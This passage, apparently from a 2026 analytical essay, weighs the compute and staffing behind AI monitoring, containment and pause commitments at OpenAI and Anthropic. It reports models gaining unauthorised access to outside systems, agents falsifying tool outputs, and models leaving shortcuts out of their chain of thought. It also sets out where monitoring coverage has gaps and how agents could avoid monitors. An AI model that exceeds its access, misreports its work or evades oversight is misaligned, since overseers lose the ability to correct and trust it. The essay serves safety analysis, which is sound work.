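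OpenAI's monitoring starts with small classifiers that read the model's activations at every word fragment it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively in the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

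This rule may matter as much as the compute, because it gives the teams authority in advance. A training run stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. In most companies, the burden of proof falls on the engineer who wants to halt an expensive run.

OpenAI also strengthened containment. In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company no longer gives its most capable models internet access during training. Three layers of isolation now separate the models from the outside world, and OpenAI keeps testing these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built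 a stop into their program. It also cuts off output if Control Room itself fails.

Safety documentation could also turn out to be important. Airlines and nuclear plants rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company still calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out which safeguards the company relies on at each stage, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. A written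 safety case would at least make the company state how much harm it expects its monitoring to prevent, which a budget does not show.

These measures have expanded substantially. OpenAI says the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it twice paused some of its training while working on them.

### What the 20% is a share of

The most quoted figure for the compute overhead of monitoring is OpenAI's estimate of "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between kinds of work. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to training it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the figure applies only to the monitored work. Some coverage missed this, including eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*,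 which described a fifth of an advanced computing cluster going to policing other networks.

Suppose a company uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for monitored inference. If monitoring adds 20% to that inference, it adds 8 units, or 8% of the original total. OpenAI has not published the share of its compute that goes to monitored inference, which is needed to convert its own 20% figure into a share of all its compute.

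The figure is also separate from the 20% that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023. Unlike that fixed amount, the monitoring budget grows with the work it covers. If OpenAI runs ten times as many agents next year under the same rule, it must buy ten times as much monitoring. This is a good way to protect a hedge's deliverable share, as long as nobody narrows the rule when chips run short. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the overhead, so it must pay for every expansion itself.

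A monitor with a fifth of the agents' compute could investigate 6% of their work. This assumes that the small classifiers use 2% of the agents' compute, which leaves 18% for the investigators, and that investigating a piece of work takes three times as much compute as the agent spent on it. The classifiers have to choose the 6% well, because the investigators don't examine the rest.

OpenAI has published one small test of what its improved monitoring catches. It replayed some internal tasks in which a model had earlier taken misaligned actions, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model looked around in other running jobs without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already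 knew what had happened in these tasks, and the agents it most needs to catch will do something it has not seen before.

### Strong safeguards or limited models

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is the best outside evidence on whether this kind of protection is large enough. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

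This distinction is the central test of size for monitoring and containment. The risk is roughly a product:

*risk = chance that a model is misaligned × chance that it could do catastrophic harm if nothing stopped it × chance that the safeguards fail to stop it*

Suppose the three numbers are 10%, 1% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.05%. Without safeguards it would be 0.1%, which many people would also call low. If the next generation of models is much more capable and the middle number rises to 50%, the risk with the same safeguards is 2.5%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the company would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 1%. A company that had relied on its low overall risk would have had no warning that it needed such an improvement.

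Limited capability is a legitimate reason to call a model safe, and Anthropic relies on it in its risk report, where the first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But this reason will stop applying as models improve, and nobody can say exactly when. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

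Anthropic is also less sure of its safeguards in the worst case. It considers them "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that shows only in some situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from severe misalignment that affects a model in most situations without the company knowing, which is the case nearest to the target scenario. Anthropic reaches a low overall risk because it thinks this case is very improbable, but here too, a low probability of needing the safeguards doesn't make them strong.

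The review was relatively lightweight, by its own description, and the reviewers could read about the monitoring but not test it. From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Evaluators with that access could run harmless imitations of sabotage and count how many the company stops, which would measure the third number in the product directly.

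### Coverage and speed

More compute helps most with coverage. Anthropic learned this after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, when they noticed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access.

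Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Compute made this possible, since no company could have done it by hand. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A search that late cannot prevent irreversible damage, so monitoring has to run while the agents work if it is to contain them.

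OpenAI's live monitoring of its agents had gaps. Among internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of activity was even eligible for monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR also found several ways that agents could in principle have avoided the monitors; OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR has not checked the fixes. An agent that misbehaved at a random moment had a 6% to 25% chance of being unmonitored, but that chance could be close to 100% for an agent that knew where the gaps were. The last few per cent of coverage are therefore worth more than the rest, although they probably also take more work, since someone has to find and connect unusual set-ups. OpenAI said in November that it now monitors all internal use of its frontier models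 with tools.

Anthropic also had gaps outside its old test records. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists lapses from the company's August report, including a case of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Speed also depends partly on compute. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model training on search tasks gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours later.

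The delay of two and a half hours was far shorter than in July, but five times the half hour that OpenAI's August rule gives its teams to decide, if the rule applied to this alert. It was also a long time given that agents in July needed only a few hours to recruit dozens of others. Almost all of the delay came after the alarm, while people were deciding what to do. Control Room's 35 seconds would have made hardly any difference, because they are counted from when somebody has decided.

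OpenAI seems to have drawn this conclusion. When its monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system now pages the security team and stops the job automatically. This works well for a clear boundary, because a model in training has no reason to be on the internet and a false alarm does little more than interrupt a run. It works less well for ambiguous behaviour, such as reading an unusual file, which an agent may do to steal information or to do its job. Stopping every agent that did so would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

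### Training that spoils the signal

Monitoring depends on signs that something is wrong, and one of the most useful is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. A model that writes that it is going to cheat is easy to catch, but if it has learned to leave that out, using more compute to read its chain of thought will not reveal the plan.

A company could accidentally teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Suppose it penalises the model in training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty unintentionally also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can then avoid some of the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Say that the number of shortcuts it mentions falls by more than half, while the share of all its shortcuts that it doesn't mention rises from 11% to 36%.

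A monitor that recognises a shortcut only if the model mentions it could have caught at most about 89% of shortcuts before the accident and at most about 64% afterwards, even if it read every word. Doubling its compute would not raise either limit. This failure is worse than a gap in coverage because it looks like progress. A manager who watched only the number of shortcuts in the reasoning would have seen it fall by more than half and might have concluded that the model needed less monitoring.

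The remedy, which costs almost no money, is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers need restraint, because penalising visible bad reasoning is an easy way to make a model look better. They also need to be careful enough to notice when a penalty reaches the reasoning by mistake. They do sometimes fail at this, and the blogger thezvi, citing Anthropic's report, also writes that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

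A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody has trained the model on that reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If a model convinces itself that an action is allowed, the action will also look allowed in its written reasoning. Better network settings would have prevented those incidents, but the models would still tend to reason this way.

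Monitoring can depend less on an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers read activations, and its investigators also look at what the agent did, which is harder to disguise than what it wrote. Records of actions can still mislead. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the July transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators saw were easy to notice, and they did not see agents succeed in editing the original records. OpenAI also tests how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short. Funding can support research into such signals, as it can for interpretability, but it can't guarantee when they will be reliable. Spending more on a monitor does not help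 if its signal has become unreliable.

### Time to review

Human reviewers remain the slowest part of the system, and their number does not rise automatically with compute. OpenAI describes a research project in which it had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent set off one false alarm per 1,000 hours, which would be a very good rate, reviewers would get ten false alarms an hour. At half an hour per alarm, five reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, which takes about 21 staff working 40-hour weeks. At one false alarm per 100 hours, the company would need about 210.

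If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had set off its own alarm, those five reviewers would have needed 70 hours to check all the alarms. They could have checked only five in the half hour that OpenAI's rule allows. This is an example of wrong-way risk, because the reviewers would be overwhelmed by the kind of event they are there to handle.

The rule that pauses an activity unless someone clears it is sensible because it works even if the reviewers fall far behind. It will last only as long as managers put up with its false alarms. A bug in the monitoring software could also set off 700 alarms at once, and the company would lose the work of 700 agents until it discovered the mistake. With a rival close behind, managers would be tempted to raise the level of suspicion needed to trigger a critical alarm, and nobody outside the company would notice.

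OpenAI expects AI models to take over most of the security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards grow as models become more capable. This is probably the only way to keep up, since a person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged would need more than 400 years of full-time work. Using models for review requires more compute instead of more people, and a company can buy compute. But Anthropic had Claude review the records of Claude models, and OpenAI also builds its defences from its own models. If the reviewer has the same blind spot as the agent, a second reviewer of the same kind will miss the same things. Staff can test for this by hiding transcripts of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer finds. The test takes little compute, but people have to think of misbehaviour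 that the model would not have thought of.

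## Plans for companies with little time or little will

OpenAI could expand its monitoring in 2026 because its leaders paid for it and accepted delays. Leaders of other companies might do neither, and even willing leaders might have only a few months before a rival overtook them. Researchers have written a plan for each situation.

### Ten people inside a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes four regimes of caution that an AI company might work under. Shlegeris developed many of the ideas with Greenblatt.

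- In the *safety case* regime, the company wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if they try hard to defeat its safeguards.
- A *rushed reasonable developer* takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to apply its safeguards carefully.
- A *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
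- In an *existential war*, the developer would be as unhappy to lose to its enemy as to lose control to AI, so it accepts far more risk.

Shlegeris expects competition to keep most companies out of the first regime. He plans for a version of the third, in which ten employees worry about catastrophic misalignment and the rest of the company only say they do. The ten could collect evidence of the danger to get their colleagues to take it more seriously. They could add safeguards that make an AI less likely to escape. They could also do alignment research, in the hope of producing a model that people could trust with further safety work.

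The company lets staff start their own projects, but these ten have little political capital. They can continue only while tolerating them is easier for the company than firing them. Their measures have to be cheap and must not make anyone else's work harder, or the company will reverse them. A measure can be as complicated as the team likes if only the team has to deal with the complexity. Shlegeris thinks that many monitoring and containment techniques meet this condition. For example, the team could read copies of AI agents' logs without asking the agents' users to change anything.

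The plan has ten staff, a small amount of compute and almost no authority. It starts from what would be left in a bad scenario, so in principle it doesn't need to be discounted for wrong-way risk. Commenters on the essay mostly argue about whether Shlegeris discounted enough.

### How much compute the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the whole company's compute. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the number reasoned that a company might have about 1,000 researchers, so a proportional share for ten people would be 1%. The commenter argued that they could get somewhat more because some of their projects, such as monitoring the company's own use of its models, would look sensible to colleagues who don't worry about misalignment.

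A commenter whom others call Rohin started from the same 1% and lowered the estimate to 0.3%. Rohin reasoned that safety staff usually need less compute than the teams that train large models, and that a careless company would consider safety work less useful than other research. Rohin added that the number wasn't crucial, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

Another commenter doubted that such a company would give 3% of its compute to a topic it didn't care about, and thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. The second point is correct if OpenAI promised a fixed amount, which would be 2% or less of its compute over the four years under the growth assumed earlier. 3% also looks high compared with Anthropic's recent figure. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week it measured, which is 3% of its total compute only if half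 of that total goes to research.

What the ten could do depends on which of these shares they get. Suppose the company's internal agents use 10% of its compute. At the overhead OpenAI reports, full monitoring would add a fifth of that, or 2% of the company's compute. A team with 3% could monitor all of the agents' work and have some compute left for research. With 1% it could monitor half of the work, and with 0.3% it could monitor only 15%.

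A team with 0.3% of the company's compute could instead scan everything with only small classifiers. If these take 2% of the agents' compute, they would use 0.2% of the company's total. The remaining 0.1% would be enough to investigate about one piece of work in 300, if each investigation takes three times the compute of the work itself. This gives little protection, but it supports Rohin's view that a small share can be useful.

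Staff would run short sooner. Ten people working 40 hours a week could keep two reviewers on duty around the clock if they did nothing else. The earlier example of 10,000 agents with very few false alarms required five on duty. The ten would therefore have to rely on AI reviewers or examine most alarms long after the event.

### Work that disturbs nobody

Rohin's main objection, which concerned authority, was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder, because production systems are complicated and even collecting information means bothering other people. Another commenter agreed that engineers leave a system alone once it barely works, and said that anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it. A third replied that Rohin was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than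 most.

Rohin later made an exception for monitoring the company's internal agents after the fact. This would disturb some work, but probably not much, and the team could combine it with analyses that the company wanted anyway. Such monitoring is valuable, but it can't stop an attack in progress. Under OpenAI's rule, an activity stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false. The ten lack the authority to enforce such a rule, and the first false alarm to interrupt an expensive training run would probably end the arrangement.

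A plan for ten people also carries wrong-way risk, because the team's access could get worse as the danger grows. A commenter pointed out that AI might let a company do its most important work with a tiny trusted group and keep the project secret from everyone else. The ten would have their chips and jobs but nothing important to monitor. Managers might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

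Shlegeris still thinks "ten is much better than zero", provided the ten people are very thoughtful. Several commenters said the choice of people would matter greatly, and one of his defenders agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

The ten would also need outside help, since many more people who worry about AI catastrophe would work elsewhere. If the careless company is well ahead of its rivals, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt. If several companies are about equal, the ten should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave public research to others. In either case, outside researchers could start developing safeguards that need few resources now. This seems the most practical part of the plan, because an outside laboratory can spend two years building a monitoring tool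 that the ten would have to install in two weeks.

### A roadmap for a responsible leader

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan, an alignment roadmap, as a supplement to *AI 2040*. It sets out the ideas of Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote *AI 2040* and describe the roadmap as a very rough draft. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company's leaders would make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they are inclined to go ahead and would take a large risk of an AI takeover to improve their chance of winning. The company has the authority that Shlegeris's ten lack, but it has very little time.

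| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safeguards and tests while models are too weak to be a major danger by themselves |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as productive | Contains models that may be secretly working against it, and gets as much safety research out of them as it can |
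| Pause | Models are capable enough to do nearly all AI research and safety work | Stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making the models trustworthy |
| After the handoff | The company judges the models ready | Lets them build their successors and deal with rivals |

The company pauses late because a more capable model can do more safety research in each month of the pause, and researchers learn more from studying it. But the company must contain increasingly dangerous models until the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control along the way, in exchange for more time to prepare the handoff.

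They would pause earlier if the company had an unusually large lead. They would also consider slowing down early if poor security let Chinese developers copy each advance, because moving faster would then gain the company very little. It could instead match China's pace and have more time overall.

### What handoff requires

If people hand off to AI models, the models have to design and align their successors, deal with outside threats and make strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen want them to be competent and trustworthy enough that each generation makes the next one more competent and trustworthy. Handoff therefore has a threshold, below which errors could grow with each generation. A model that is nearly trustworthy enough could lead to the same disaster as a much less trustworthy one, only later.

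The company would first have to rule out scheming, in which a model deliberately misleads its testers, because a scheming model could pass any test of its behaviour. Researchers would try their methods on models they had deliberately made deceptive or had caught deceiving them, and hope that the methods that worked also worked on the model they needed to check. They would then write tests that resembled the work the models would do after the handoff, train the models on some of these tests, and use others only to check whether the improvement generalised.

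The most important work is also the hardest to test models on, because nobody can quickly grade an answer to an open question about AI safety or long-term strategy. One suggestion is to see whether a model can rediscover good unpublished research. Another is to give it only the knowledge available in 2005 and judge its strategic ideas with hindsight. These tests seem useful, but a model might do well on them and still fail at a problem that no person has solved.

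Testing could fail visibly or take longer than the lead allows. It could also fail without anyone noticing, and the company would then hand over to models it wrongly trusted.

### Why some of the lead must remain

If the company used up its whole lead before the handoff, its models would start level with a rival that might spend nothing on safety. They would still have to check every new generation of models while they raced. If good alignment methods turned out to need few resources, the company's models could share those methods with the rival. Otherwise they would have to outpace the rival, persuade governments to stop it, or sabotage it, all of which take time.

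Suppose the company is six months ahead and spends five of them on the pause. If safety checks then make its progress 20% slower than the rival's, the remaining month of lead disappears after five months. If the pause had left half a month of lead, that would disappear after two and a half months. A longer pause makes a bad handoff less likely but gives a good one less time to succeed.

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies will plan this carefully. They expect companies to raise capabilities too fast and put off any deliberate handoff until people can no longer follow what the models are doing and have handed over to them without deciding to. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to making handoff the plan at all. He writes that most company leaders know handoff is deeply unwanted but have nothing better. He knows of only one alternative that isn't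 at least as bad: not building superintelligent AI.

### How much work a lead contains

A month of lead is more useful if AI speeds up safety researchers. The best evidence about such speed-ups is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

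*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it did not settle the matter even for METR's own staff.

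Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress has doubled, researchers' labour must have sped up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, and AI researchers speed up only the methods, so methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, which need compute. If labour and compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

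Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, so that six months would feel like five years. The estimate is very uncertain, though staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Kwa (2026), who is also at METR, used the amount of code Anthropic merges to calculate that coding agents alone had made its researchers more than twice as productive, and noted that some colleagues disagreed. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. The figure would also be lower if Tadepalli is right that compute explains much of the acceleration.

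Even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would give safety research less than ten times the progress. Greenblatt's rough guess is that safety labour speeds up by the AI research speed-up raised to the power 0.6, because safety work is harder to check. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would then speed up safety labour about fourfold. If safety research also needs compute, in the proportions of the formula in the section on compute, four times the labour with the same chips gives only about 2.1 times the progress.

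Meanwhile, the lead may shrink. If a company that is six months ahead at the 2024–25 pace stops advancing, a rival moving at twice that pace will catch up in three months. The table shows how much safety progress the company could make before then, in months of work at the 2024–25 pace.

| Rival's pace compared with 2024–25 | Time until it catches up | Safety progress with the same compute | Safety progress with ten times the compute |
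|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 13 months' worth | 36 months' worth |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 months | 9 months' worth | 26 months' worth |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months' worth | 18 months' worth |
| 3 times | 2 months | 4 months' worth | 12 months' worth |

If the rival has doubled its pace as well, a safety team with the same compute gets about as much done as it would have without AI help. The team gets much more done if the rival has not sped up, or if the company moves chips from its paused capability research to safety. The part of the lead that the company keeps for after the handoff also reduces the time available for this work.

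The need for human checking could slow the work further. Suppose a project contains ten months of work, including two months of human checking that AI can't speed up. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months. If AI then doubles its speed, the project still takes 2.4 months. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck near the handoff, because a company that can't yet trust its models has to hold them back until people understand the models' research.

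The acceleration may also mean that the time to prepare is over. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic has passed the threefold speed-up at which the roadmap's second phase begins. Larsen guesses that the speed-up will be between five and a hundred times when the company should pause, so a tenfold speed-up is already within his range. But the roadmap defines that point by what models can do, and Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August.

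Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that AI research at Anthropic could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year. If Greenblatt, who co-wrote the roadmap, was surprised, many safety teams are probably working to timelines that are too long.

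### Recommending a hedge that is probably too small

Greenblatt and Larsen say that the resources in their plan cannot ensure a high degree of safety, and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome. They also expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice. It can still make sense to recommend such a plan, because it can change the outcome even if most of the risk remains. If the risk of takeover were 80% without the plan and 60% with it, takeover would still be the most likely outcome, but the plan would prevent it in one fifth of all cases.

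Whether the roadmap achieves this depends on which of its measures reduces the risk. Several could help even if the rest failed. Containment might stop a model from sabotaging its successor, and proof that a model was scheming might persuade a government to step in. The handoff, however, requires the models to reach a threshold, and three months of research that brought them only halfway there would add little safety. A company that foresaw this would do better to use those months to win more time. The roadmap allows for this by having AI systems develop ways to verify international agreements and demonstrate the danger to governments.

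Publishing a weak plan could also do harm if it made companies more willing to take risks, as insurance may have done for banks that bought too many mortgage securities. A chief executive could point to the roadmap as evidence that experts had found a responsible way to go ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen partly guard against this by stating the risk bluntly. They also discuss an alternative in which the company stops, lets a rival take the lead and gives the rival whatever safety research it has produced. They think chief executives would hardly ever agree to this, but that it might look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight.

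The main text of *AI 2040* takes a similar position. The AI Futures Project agrees that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but does not want to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. It recommends an international agreement and leaves the roadmap to a supplement. A group can prepare for a scenario it is trying to prevent, as long as nobody mistakes the preparation for its preferred plan.

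### Which level of will to plan for

A funder with one more unit of effort can try to make poor scenarios less dangerous or better ones more likely. Let p be the chance of a good international agreement, G the risk of catastrophe with it and B the risk without it. Then

*total risk = p × G + (1 − p) × B*

The AI Futures Project's range for p includes 10%, and Kokotajlo estimates G at 15%. With those values, if B is 70%, the total risk is 64.5%. Reducing B by ten points would lower the total by nine. To get the same reduction by making an agreement more likely, a funder would have to raise p from 10% to about 26%.

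Shlegeris argues for working on B. He thinks that if powerful AI comes soon, at least some leading companies will quite probably have no more will than in his scenario, and that ten capable people could reduce the danger substantially. He worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead. One commenter pointed out that the most likely scenario isn't necessarily the best one to work on, since some plans would help far more than others in the futures that suit them. Another, who had argued for years that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, replied that it was still a bad pattern to neglect this case for being hard to plan for.

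The AI Futures Project replies that p depends on what people ask for, and that a good plan can happen if enough people advocate it instead of the lesser evil. There is some precedent for this. The blogger Scott Alexander, who agrees that a global pause should be the first choice, recalls that AI safety researchers thought a pause unlikely until about 2023. They became more hopeful when ChatGPT drew the public's attention. But that change followed a new product, so it is weak evidence for what advocates can achieve by themselves.

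Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thinks opinion has since moved too far toward "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that companies and their worried employees should simply stop. His "Plan C" is broader than Greenblatt's: the safety-minded companies coordinate a pause for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time on alignment. He wants people to work hardest for a global pause but keep this plan ready, and he objects to giving up the backup to make a global pause only a tiny bit more likely.

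In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin answered that the backup amounts in practice to acceleration (Vitalik, 2026). The good companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that they have time to make it safe before others catch up. Any company can think of itself as the good one, so several could follow this plan at once and shorten each other's leads. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts some risk that the safety-minded companies will fail to agree on a pause.

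Under the formula, even if preparing the backup halved the chance of an agreement, lowering B from 70% to 60% would still cut the total risk by almost seven percentage points. But if the race to stay ahead also left less time for safety research, B might not fall at all, and the funder would have increased the total risk. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one can prepare for a poor scenario without making it more likely.

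Alexander's backup and the roadmap both need a responsible company in the lead, which gives that company a reason to race. Low-budget monitoring tools designed for ten people inside a careless company don't need a responsible company to be ahead, and outside researchers can develop them while others campaign for a treaty. The tools compete with the campaign for money and staff but don't otherwise work against it.

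People are harder to share, because an employee who resigns publicly to raise the alarm can no longer be one of the ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that such resignations obviously work, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should have a very good reason not to stop. Shlegeris usually advises people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. One resignation would remove a tenth of a team of ten, but would have little effect on the safeguards of a company with two hundred safety staff.

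## Promises to pause when rivals do not

A company that waits for a crisis to decide whether to pause will be deciding when it has the most to lose by pausing. Several AI companies have therefore promised in advance to pause under stated conditions. These promises are meant for a scenario in which a new model turns out to be dangerous before the company has the safeguards for it, while rivals keep training and releasing their own models. If the rivals paused too, the company would lose little by pausing, and there would be little need for a promise.

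### How a conditional promise works

These promises, also called if-then commitments, have three parts. The company tests whether a model has reached a certain danger level, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It names the safeguards such a model needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops training the model or keeps it off the market until they are.

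The size of a promise to pause is the cost the company will bear to keep it. Its budget doesn't measure this, because a few people can write the promise with almost no compute. Suppose each week of a pause costs a company $200 million in lost profit and market position, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion because staff would leave and customers would trust it less. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise for five weeks. If a rival was about to overtake it and each week cost $1 billion, it would keep the promise for one week. The competition that the promise was meant to withstand would shorten the pause by 80%, which is another example of wrong-way risk.

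Leaders who care about more than money might keep to a pause for longer. But they can also rewrite a voluntary promise before they have to act on it, and that may harm them much less than openly breaking it.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarises the original as a promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't protect a model adequately before the model reached the next level.

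The promise worked while it was practical to keep. It led Anthropic to build filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company switched on for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had done this alone and at a reasonable cost. The company had defined the early danger levels in detail but left the later ones largely blank, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It also hoped that by the time models reached those levels, governments would help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

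On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version. Its explanation shows that all three parts of the promise had run into problems.

Anthropic's tests for biological risk no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had taken precautions in doubtful cases, but uncertainty about the risk made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

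Anthropic could not put some of the safeguards in place. The most dangerous models would have needed security that could stop the best-equipped states from stealing them. The research organisation RAND had judged such security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would do more, but the political climate had turned against regulation.

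Pausing while rivals continued might also have done harm. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its earlier promise to pause had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argued that if it paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

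The original promise could therefore have committed Anthropic to a pause that it could not end on its own. If a model needed security that required a government's help, the company would have had to wait for that help. Few companies would accept such a pause, so the promise would probably have restrained Anthropic much less than its wording implied. Anthropic could have kept the promise by setting easy requirements for the levels it had not yet defined, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

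The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when the company must still delay. The appendix covers models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024.

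| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
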